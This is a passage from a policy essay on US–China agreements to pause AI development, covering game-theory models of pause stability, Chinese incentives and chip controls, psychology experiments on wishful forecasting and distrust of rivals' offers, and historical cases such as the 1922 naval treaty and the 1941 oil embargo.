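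For the follower, the window is the time it would need to overtake the paused leader. In the model, this starts at 12 months although the follower is only six months behind, because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work, and that help fades as it catches up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year of full compliance and to 5.7 months after two years. It falls below the critical value at month 18.9, even though neither side has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

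### What moves the date

Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and changing one input at a time shifts the date considerably, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
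| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gets no help from its work | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

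A smaller gap between the two sides makes agreement harder. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two sides also have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating side ahead. An agreement can then start only if a breakout must produce a lead of at least 6.89 months to matter.

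An agreement to pause is also harder to sustain when governments see either too little danger or too much. If development at full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, pausing would gain the two countries too little to justify monitoring, and the agreement would end almost immediately. In Gan's base scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4.

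The result also depends on Gan's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out all 36 months would still reach the final level of AI after the leader. If only finishing first matters, cheating gains the follower nothing, and the clock no longer applies to it.

Even when the payoffs favor a deal, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too. So the model can identify deals that a self-interested rival would reject, but it can't predict that the rival will accept the others.

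### Would China accept second place?

Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject permanent second place, so they argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development. The supporter of a pause in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue expects China to be keener to stop if it is losing. An essay in Lawfare describes a fear that could support either view: the runner-up might face annihilation in a war against a country whose AI had made it militarily unassailable. A government with that fear would hate to be fixed in second place but would also want to stop a race it expected to lose.

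An invented example helps to separate the two cases. Say that control over advanced AI is worth 100 and that a race carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, while a pause carries none. A freeze locks in today's odds, which are 80 to 20 in America's favour. An equal deal gives each side 50. What each option is worth to China depends on what its leaders believe:

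| Chinese leaders' belief | Racing | Freeze at today's odds | Equal deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has a 20 percent chance of winning | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| China has a 50 percent chance of winning | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| China has a 50 percent chance, and there is no risk of catastrophe | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Chinese leaders who expect to lose would take either deal, but those who expect to catch up would refuse the freeze, as Salib and Goldstein predict. The claim that the side behind gains most is true of the equal deal but not of the freeze. Even if China expected to lose, it would gain only 4 from the freeze, while the United States would gain 16 (80 instead of 64). The two camps are therefore partly arguing about different deals.

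The United States would do better by racing than by accepting the equal deal (64 against 50). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise concludes that the side far ahead may be the one reluctant to agree, and suggests that the side behind could offer concessions. In the example, both sides would do better with a 65 to 35 split than by racing. The paper adds that even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning might gain by signing, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks doom is.

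A pause can be temporary, and a deal could even allow China to catch up with the United States. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals that each choose how fast to develop. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced rival gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low enough, both race. If it is high enough for restraint to hold, the follower still races until it draws level, the leader may pause to let safety research catch up, and both can pause once they are tied. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. China would have little reason to object to such an arrangement, but the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

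*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the side behind would be keener to accept a limit. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader can be cautious because it will probably win anyway, whereas the laggard's only chance of winning is to cut corners while the leader is being careful. The laggard races if it doesn't think a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh that chance. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.

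Roussel and colleagues also find, as Gan does, that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are closely matched. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, joint restraint begins when the two sides are tied. Secrecy probably explains most of the difference. Firms in their model see each other's progress immediately, so neither can get far ahead before the other reacts. When firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing becomes harder to sustain. A forecast about two closely matched AI powers may therefore depend more on how much each can see of the other's progress than on the size of the gap between them.

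China's response therefore depends on its beliefs about its own prospects and about the danger. The evidence on its prospects is mixed. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would cap its progress just as its advantages began to matter. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months after American crackdowns on chip rental and distillation. On one index of model ability, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. If Chinese leaders also expect the gap to widen, a freeze should appeal to them more than it did in September.

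Chan's account of how Chinese policymakers see the danger makes a deal look less likely. If they think that runaway AI is far off, they are closest to the bottom row of the table, where racing is at least as good as any deal. Gan's formulas give a similar result. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from a pause, 0.9 comes from lower risk. Without that gain, the chance of discovery needed to deter a breach rises from 32 to 70 percent, and neither side would accept what it takes to reach that level.

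Gan's main example also leaves out the complaint about second place, because a pause gives each country the same half share of control it would expect from a race. Suppose that the follower still expects half from a race but only 40 percent after a freeze. If nobody had to check on it, it would still gain by signing, even with a share of about 8 percent. But a worse deal also makes cheating more tempting. Once the follower's share falls below about 43 percent, the burden of deterring it exceeds its gain from the agreement, even in the first month. By this calculation, a modest sense of unfairness could prevent a deal that both sides preferred to racing.

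### Threatening to throttle

Salib and Goldstein propose making refusal worse. In the invented example, a threat would work if it convinced Chinese leaders that their chance of winning the race was below 25 percent, since racing would then be worth less than the 20 they get from a freeze. If they saw no risk of catastrophe, the threat would have to push their estimate below 20 percent. This can succeed only if the United States is able to slow China that much, China believes that it would, and China expects relief if it signs.

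America's new chip controls seem able to hurt China's AI industry, at least for a year or so. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign computing provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president has said the company will train its models more slowly. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more vulnerable, because they make no profit and need new models to raise money. But the largest Chinese companies are thought to hold big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing power to rent in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

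It is more doubtful that China would find American pressure credible, since China can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the Trump administration as wanting to hold China back without provoking new limits on rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that Washington would keep up the pressure once those supplies stopped.

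The weakest assumption is probably that Beijing would expect relief if it signed. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026 without offering to loosen them in return for pacing, and Chinese experts had already told the Global Times that they suspected containment. If Beijing expects restrictions whether or not it signs, threatening them gives it no reason to sign. The United States could still use the controls in a trade, but it would have to be willing to give them up.

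Throttling would have a mixed effect on a deal once signed. Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and that halving what it learns from the leader lengthens it to almost 15. The extra time makes it easier to respond to cheating before it's too late. But a weakened follower also expects less from the future. If the leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, instead of half, the last month in which a deal is workable moves from 18.9 to 2.9. Gan doesn't model the two effects together, so we don't know which is larger.

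### If American laboratories slowed down alone

In the decision rule at the start of this section, the side that slowed first lost 4 if its rival refused to follow. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article is in effect an attempt to estimate that loss.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models, now six to seven months behind American ones, would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. The article calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distillation, drafting includes copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, buying training data for much less once it is a few months old, reading published research, and stealing secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting accounts for more than the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation alone. It also adds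 about two months to the measured American lead to allow for unreleased models.

In one of the article's two scenarios, the United States restricts what laboratories can use, for example by capping their compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects much of the American lead to survive this, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. A rough calculation from the Institute for Progress's figures (13 months for 16 times the compute) supports this. Each doubling is worth a little over three months, so American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead.

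In the other scenario, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay each release by another six. Chinese developers then wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or widen. This isn't pacing, because it would not slow the growth of AI capabilities inside American companies. According to ChinaTalk, though, American regulation is heading this way.

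Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argues that America's real advantage is its roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. But he also says that a single leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. By the arithmetic above, that ratio predicts a lead of about six months, which is close to the gap Epoch AI observes, so drafting would explain almost none of the gap. The estimate of how much China gains by following therefore depends heavily on whether one compares whole industries or single laboratories. If single laboratories are the right comparison, China would lose less from an American slowdown than ChinaTalk expects.

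Gan's figure of 81 percent follows from an assumed lag of six months and catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent support for a large drafting effect either.

American companies may also have cut off much of the distillation already. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new defences reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow, which would make slowing down easier. But holding back releases would then deprive Chinese developers of less. The defences work worst for coding, because the model's edits and test runs happen on the customer's own machine, where a distiller can record them.

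A country can also keep its lead and still be less safe. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower races. The leader stays ahead throughout, yet the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the slowdown comes late and lets the follower draw close when AI is most dangerous. A 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the chance to 29 percent, assuming the danger ends when either country reaches the final level of AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, the chance is 94 percent.

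Whether the United States would feel able to slow down depends on how much of its lead it is willing to lose. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead over China would be enough. Several had told her that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer.

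## Experiments on wishful inference and distrust of rivals' offers

A country that is considering proposing a limit on AI to a rival needs to estimate how likely the rival is to accept. Formal models take that estimate as given. Psychologists have tested whether people's wishes bias such estimates, mostly with card games, football and mock lawsuits. None of the experiments below concerned AI, but several put participants in a position much like an official's, where they worked for one side, read ambiguous evidence and had to predict what somebody else would decide.

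### Whether hope changes a prediction

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Surveys have found this pattern in many elections since. Wishful inference could explain it, but some people may also have backed a candidate because they thought he would win, and the same news may have shaped both their preference and their forecast. All three explanations are also possible when people's opinions about an AI deal with China match their expectations of it.

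To show that hoping for an outcome makes people expect it, an experimenter has to control what they hope for. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, searched for every study that had done so and found only 17 reports. They excluded studies in which people could affect the outcome, because a runner who wants to win a race may try harder and so be right to expect a win.

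Most of the studies used cards. In what may have been the first, from 1951, children saw packs with a known share of picture cards and said whether they expected to draw one. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half expected a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Undergraduates who played the same game showed a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61 percent expected the marked card when it would win them points and 48 percent when it would lose them points.

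Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of this kind, with 841 people. The odds that someone predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. So if half of a group predicted a card that would hurt them, about 69 percent would predict the same card when it would help them. But the effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes or no. Across nine samples and 286 people, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations.

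Five later experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported an explanation called biased guessing. On this explanation, people with no good reason to say yes or no guess the outcome they want, without necessarily thinking it more probable. This fits the card games, where the effect tended to be largest when the chances were even.

The card experiments do not show that governments could avoid the problem by asking analysts for percentages. Hope probably did not affect the percentages in those experiments because a card player can work them out from the pack, which nobody can do for China's response to a treaty. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on less artificial events, such as darts matches and trivia contests, and four of them detected a bias in people's probabilities. The average effect in five of the seven, which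 had 409 participants in total, was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. The other two found no significant effect but did not report enough data to include, so the true average may be smaller.

Two of the seven are especially relevant to forecasts about rivals. In one, from 1999, people would win $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round contest. They showed no bias when they had no news of its progress. When they learned that a contestant had won the first round, they gave the news more weight if they would profit from that contestant's victory. People's hopes seem to have biased them only when they had some evidence to interpret. An analyst who wants a deal with China might similarly read too much into one friendly act, such as Beijing's suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States.

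In the other experiment, people predicted how a teammate would do against an opponent in a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music, even though the opponent faced the same questions. They seem to have thought mainly about their own side. An American who focuses on how much a mutual slowdown would hurt American laboratories could make the same mistake and be too pessimistic about how those laboratories would fare against their rivals.

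### Seventeen weeks of football

Laboratory prizes may be too small to make people care much about the outcome, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied fans of American professional football, who already cared. Every week of the 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of each game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, with less for larger errors, and the most accurate fan each week won a $50 gift card. The analysis covered the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

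Fans picked their favourite team to win about 69 percent of the time, although those teams won exactly half of their games. Good teams attract more fans, so Massey and colleagues adjusted for each team's strength and for how well the fan knew it. Fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The bias was stronger when fans had a stronger desire for their team to win that week's game, and it was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

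As the season went on, the fans got better at telling which games their favourite team would win and which it would lose, but they kept predicting too many wins. By analogy, an experienced China analyst might be good at judging which of two proposals Beijing would like better and still overestimate its willingness to accept either.

The bias was largest when the result was hardest to predict. When bookmakers' point spreads implied an even chance, fans picked their own team about 70 percent of the time. They treated games as even when their team had a 30 percent chance of winning. In the earlier invented example, a 29 percent chance of acceptance was enough to justify slowing down first. A bias of this size could easily lead a hopeful official to estimate a chance above that threshold when the real chance was below it.

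Massey and colleagues could not randomly assign people a favourite team, so their case against other explanations depends on statistical adjustments. They also worried that fans might pick their own team out of loyalty without believing it would win. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this by promising people either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting a single game. Even for $50, fans of one of the teams were much more likely to pick it than people who supported neither. Optimism was also strong among people whose answers to follow-up questions suggested that they believed their own predictions. At least some of the bias was therefore sincere, making it wishful inference rather than advocacy.

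### Predicting from one side of a dispute

Officials may defend a policy only because it is their job. A set of experiments on lawsuits tested whether such a role is enough to bias a prediction.

The best known is by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. The design, as set out in a lecture by Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000:

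1. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had the same pages.
2. Each guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000.
3. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes of delay added $5,000 to each side's legal fees.
4. If they failed, the driver paid the judge's award, which was $30,560.

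The experimenters varied only when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case, and others after reading it and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake when they began to bargain, so the likely cause is that knowing one's side changes how one reads the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that in their earlier experiments, plaintiffs expected almost twice as large an award as defendants did.

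Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and also found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first. But the difference was much smaller, and their statistical comparison favoured a model with no effect. They still considered the replication a success because its results were largely consistent with the original ones. They also traced the effect to the way people weighed the legal arguments. The replication leaves the size of the effect on settlements in doubt, though there is other, stronger evidence that taking a side biases predictions.

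Some of that evidence comes from *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020). Over six semesters, 391 law students simulated a US Supreme Court argument in a real insider-trading case. Spamann randomly assigned each student to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as a justice. Afterwards, half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with a fifth of the defendant's lawyers and two-fifths of the justices. Most students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less, and those who had held them for five days were no more biased.

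The Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, so nobody could check these predictions against a ruling. Spamann could still detect error, because the two groups differed only by chance before they took their roles, and a systematic gap between their predictions means that at least one group was wrong. This method would suit AI restrictions well, because governments will never try most of the ones that people argue about. An agency could assign some analysts to argue for a chip control and others to argue against it, then ask all of them how China would respond. The gap between their answers would measure the bias that comes from taking a side, but it would not reveal the right answer or show that every analyst was biased. Spamann's 30-point gap could have arisen even if 70 percent of the students were unaffected.

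Spamann avoids the terms "optimism bias" and "motivated reasoning" because of a finding in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013). Participants sketched a case for the prosecution or the defence, and their bias remained after they had given up the role and had nothing left to gain from it. Building a case may itself make the case look stronger. An official who writes a memo in favour of an export control might therefore come to overrate the control, even without caring much at first whether the government adopted it.

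### Fairness and who makes the offer

People on opposite sides also disagree about what deal would be fair. In a 1979 experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants said how much someone should get for ten hours of work if another person had earned $25 for seven. They thought $35.24 was fair if they had worked the ten hours themselves, but $30.29 if somebody else had. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias among people bargaining under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money.

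Even a small gap, like this one of about $5, could matter in negotiations over AI, where deals may leave little room for disagreement. In Gan's model of a pause, no deal was possible once the follower's share of control was cut from half to below about 43 percent. American negotiators might sincerely think it fair to divide control according to today's computing power, while Chinese negotiators might think it fair to count China's faster growth in electricity supply. Each side would then see the other's proposal as an attempt to cheat it.

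People may also dislike an offer simply because of who made it, a bias called reactive devaluation. *Bounded Awareness* (2005), a review of research on decision-making, lists this among the common errors of negotiators. In the classic test, Lee Ross and colleagues showed Americans a proposal for cutting nuclear arms and varied only the name attached to it. People thought it less favourable to the United States when they believed it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev than when they believed it came from President Ronald Reagan. Similarly, Maoz and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews liked an Israeli-written peace plan less when they thought the Palestinians had proposed it.

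These results don't prove that anyone was irrational, because who proposes a plan is evidence about whether it is fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks an arms plan is equally likely to be fair or to hide a disadvantage for the reader's country. A rival would propose it 40 percent of the time if it were fair and 80 percent of the time if it hid a disadvantage. Learning that the rival proposed it should lower the reader's estimate that it is fair from 50 percent to 33 percent. An experiment that changes only the proposer's name can show that people react to the source, but it can't show that they overreact unless the experimenter knows how much reaction is justified.

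Forecasters have to allow for distrust of a rival's offer whether or not it is reasonable. A survey that asks Chinese respondents whether they would support a cap on AI training, without saying who proposed it, may overstate their support for a cap proposed by Washington. A direct test would show Chinese and American respondents the same pacing proposal and vary who wrote it and whether the other country had already slowed down. The second variation would separate people who dislike the limit itself from people who would accept it once the rival had acted.

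### Reading a rival's behaviour

A country whose words and offers are distrusted can try to prove its intentions through costly signals. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that they responded to such signals but differed in how much weight they gave them. The members' general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

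Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) studied the opposite kind of signal, one meant to reassure, in two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals increased trust mainly among people who had needed the least reassurance, which pushed opinions further apart. If American officials react in the same way, a costly Chinese concession on AI might win over those who already favoured a deal and do little to persuade the rest. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens. The Knesset study suggests that politicians' outlooks matter too, but not that politicians would divide in the same way over a concession.

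People can also disagree about what they see. In a study published in 1954, students at Princeton and Dartmouth watched the same rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. Monitors of an AI agreement would face a harder task, because a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use has several innocent explanations. Two governments could look at the same readings and disagree in good faith about whether anyone had broken the rules.

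Hope can affect how people interpret the wording of a forecast. Krizan and Windschitl describe a 1992 experiment in which people were given someone else's verbal estimate, such as "likely", of where a spinner would land. Most took the words to mean a higher chance when that result would win them money than when it would lose them money. A minister who hopes China will accept a limit, and reads that it is "likely" to, may therefore assume a higher chance than the analyst meant.

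Suspicion can change how a rival behaves, as well as how people see the rival. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which some participants staged a theft of $100 and others did nothing wrong. Interrogators then questioned them, after hearing either that 80 percent of suspects were guilty or that only 20 percent were. Interrogators who expected guilt were more likely to judge suspects guilty. People who only listened to recordings thought that these interrogators' suspects sounded more defensive. They judged 40 percent of them guilty, compared with 30 percent of the suspects whose interrogators had expected innocence.

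The 10-point difference among listeners was statistically weak, but the interrogators also said they had pressed hardest on the suspects who were in fact innocent. Something similar could happen between governments. If Washington expected China to cheat, it might demand unusually intrusive inspections. Beijing might resist them to protect military secrets, and American analysts could then take the resistance as proof that they had been right.

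### Remedies that experimenters have tried

A common suggestion for correcting these biases is to make people argue the opponent's case. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein tried a version of this by having negotiators write an essay about the other side's point of view, but it didn't work. Several other obvious remedies have also failed.

| Remedy | Result | Source |
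|---|---|---|
| Telling people about the bias | No effect on predictions or settlements | Babcock and colleagues |
| Reminding advocates to answer as neutral observers | A gap of 26 points between the two sides, against 31 without the reminder; too small a difference to distinguish from chance | Spamann |
| Rewarding or urging accuracy in card games | Odds ratio of 2.09, against 2.31 without; also within chance | Krizan and Windschitl |
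| Writing an essay on the other side's view | No effect | Scientific American |
| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Settlements rose from 65 to 96 percent | Babcock and colleagues |
| Estimating each part of a probability calculation separately, then seeing the result | Removed the bias in a 2018 study of people who were not lawyers | Spamann |

People who were warned about the bias learned to expect it in their opponents, but thought they were immune themselves.

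Babcock and colleagues tested the effect of listing weaknesses on 98 business students, using the motorcycle case again. Half of the pairs read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed some of their own. The average gap between what plaintiffs and defendants expected from the judge was about $4,700 in these pairs, compared with $21,800 in the others. Only one of the 23 pairs that made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 that did not, but the sample was small. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may have adjusted their guesses to fit the hint. Scientific American's account of the same line of research reports only that listing weaknesses helped a bit.

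It isn't clear why listing weaknesses should work better than writing an essay for the other side. Perhaps people can describe an opponent's view fluently without doubting their own, whereas listing weaknesses makes them look for specific places where they might be wrong. An official who favours a new chip control would, by this method, list the ways Chinese firms could get round it rather than write a speech for the Chinese commerce ministry.

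Another approach is to have people make predictions before they know which side they will argue. In the 1995 experiment, people who did this settled more often. Spamann also suggests that students who had first considered the case neutrally might have kept a more neutral view. Governments could similarly collect forecasts of a rival's response before deciding who will argue for a restriction. This would be hard in an agency whose whole job is to write export controls, since its staff know their side before any proposal arrives, but analysts elsewhere in government could make the first forecast.

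### From students to governments

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, whereas governments employ people with far more knowledge and practice. The evidence on professionals suggests that expertise alone does little to prevent these errors. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case heading for trial, and how confident they were of achieving it. The outcomes showed that the lawyers had been overconfident, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. These lawyers had some choice about whom to represent, as Spamann points out, so the study can't show that representing a client caused the error.

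*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) avoids that problem by assigning participants their affiliations in experiments, the first of which recruited staff from a major accounting firm. Participants' judgements shifted towards the party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. Officials who publicly predict that a control will work may likewise be sincere, even if they make the prediction because of the role they hold.

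*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side listed the nearby districts it considered comparable for setting salaries. The unions tended to list higher-paying districts than the boards did, and strikes were more likely where the lists differed more. Of these studies, this is the closest to bargaining between governments, because the negotiators were experienced and represented large organisations. It is also the hardest to interpret because, as Autor notes, the negotiators may have chosen their lists for tactical reasons, and some third factor may have caused both the disagreement and the strikes.

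Governments differ from all these groups in ways that could make the bias either weaker or stronger. An official's forecast usually passes through several agencies, whose biases may partly cancel out. When the US Treasury and the Commerce Department disagree about a chip control, each has a reason to look for errors in the other's prediction. But if the agency that wins the argument also supplies the forecast the president sees, the disagreement does little to correct the bias. The experiments tested only individuals or pairs, so they don't show which of these outcomes is more common.

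The stakes are also far higher for officials, which gives them a better reason to be careful but also more to hope for, and the football fans were most biased about the games they most wanted to win. The fans got a clear result every week, while a government may wait years to learn how a rival has responded to a restriction. If it drops a proposal because it expects a refusal, it never learns whether the rival would have agreed.

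People may learn little even from clear results. Babcock and colleagues argue that a lawyer who gets worse verdicts than expected would need many of them before suspecting their own judgement, because it is easier to conclude that the judges were unfair. Similarly, an official whose forecast about China fails can say that Beijing acted in bad faith instead of admitting that the forecast was too hopeful.

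## Four historical predictions checked against the other side's records

A government that restricts a rival may wait decades to learn what the rival was thinking. For the four restrictions below, codebreaking, defectors, memoirs and archives have since revealed much of this, but the evidence is uneven. The main American intelligence estimates of 1961 are now public, while the Soviet Central Committee papers that historians have obtained on biological weapons begin only in 1986, about 15 years after the relevant decision.

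### Japan's naval ratio, 1921 to 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large shipbuilding programmes, and President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington to agree on limits. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations at the opening by proposing that they scrap many battleships and stop building new ones. The main issue for Japan was its tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers relative to the two larger navies. Japan wanted 70,000 tons for every 100,000 tons of American ships (a 5-5-3.5 ratio between the American, British and Japanese navies), while the Americans and the British demanded that it accept 60,000 (5-5-3). Naval officers on both sides thought this difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

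Hughes needed to know whether Japan would refuse 5-5-3, and he had unusually good evidence from Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, which the State Department and the Army funded jointly. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's staff broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The Japanese government was still working out its naval policy when the talks began, so it had to cable instructions to its delegates, including the lowest ratio it would accept. The Americans held out for 5-5-3 and got it. The NSA credits Yardley's bureau with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan.

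The U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* is less sure that the cables decided the outcome. The United States and Britain both wanted the 5-5-3 ratio and were in a strong position, so Japan might have given way regardless. The New York Times also guessed Japan's minimum without access to the cables. Perhaps the cables mostly gave Hughes the confidence to hold firm without fearing that he would wreck the conference.

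Which country got the better deal is also debatable. Japan was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen much further behind if everyone had kept building. It scrapped far fewer ships than the other two, and the United States scrapped the most. Afterwards Britain and Japan built up to their limits and added ships of types that the treaty left unregulated, while the United States was unwilling to pay for either. Hughes had excellent evidence about Japan, but he couldn't use it to predict what his own country would later spend. According to the same U.S. Department of Defense history, the true balance slid almost to 5-4-3, with the Americans second. At that ratio Japan had 75 percent of American strength, more than the 70 percent it had asked for in Washington.

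Two later naval conferences suggest that reading a rival's cables does not guarantee a deal. In 1927, British codebreakers could read all the major American and Japanese systems, yet talks in Geneva collapsed because Britain wanted a higher cruiser limit than any American government would pay to match. In 1930, the British could follow every delegation's messages, but Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald still accepted many American demands to cut the British fleet because he cared more about winning American support for disarmament in general.

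### The oil embargo of 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan was at war in China and moving troops into southern Indochina, a French colony. The United States had been restricting exports to Japan for a year, starting with aviation fuel and some kinds of scrap metal, but President Franklin Roosevelt had resisted a total ban on crude oil. According to Defense Media Network's account of this economic war, he hoped the threat of a complete embargo would be enough. Such a threat gives the other side something to lose, and carrying it out removes that leverage.

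State Department officials predicted that a full oil cutoff might lead to war with Japan, according to a document published by the department's Office of the Historian. They thought it might also push Japan into attacking, or give it an excuse to attack, the Netherlands Indies (now Indonesia), which were helpless after Germany had occupied the Netherlands. But The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* reports that Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, favoured a "bullet-proof freeze" on oil shipments and claimed that it would not provoke war.

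In late July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed an American licence for each purchase. According to The Globalist, he intended to keep granting licences for oil. But a committee of three, dominated by Acheson, decided which licences to grant, and it let almost no oil through. That summer Roosevelt went to a shipboard conference off Newfoundland, and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, was on holiday.

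On July 24, Japan's foreign ministry had already cabled its embassy in Washington that a freeze or a general oil embargo would stir up public opinion in Japan, according to a transcription in *Japanese-American relations*. The cable was in a cipher that American codebreakers could read. A government has less reason to bluff its own ambassador than to bluff a rival, although Tokyo may have expected the ambassador to pass the warning on.

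The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Magic Background of Pearl Harbor*, an official history based on decrypted Japanese messages, places Japan's decision to move south at the beginning of July, some three weeks before the freeze. The freeze limited how long Japan could wait, but it didn't start the expansion. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a blog post, puts Japan's remaining fuel at 18 to 24 months' supply, or less if it fought more widely. Commentary from JACAR, a Japanese government archive, describes a growing belief in the army that the country would run out of resources. On September 6, at a conference in the emperor's presence, Japan's leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October while continuing to negotiate. Six days later, the war minister told students to economise because of the oil embargo.

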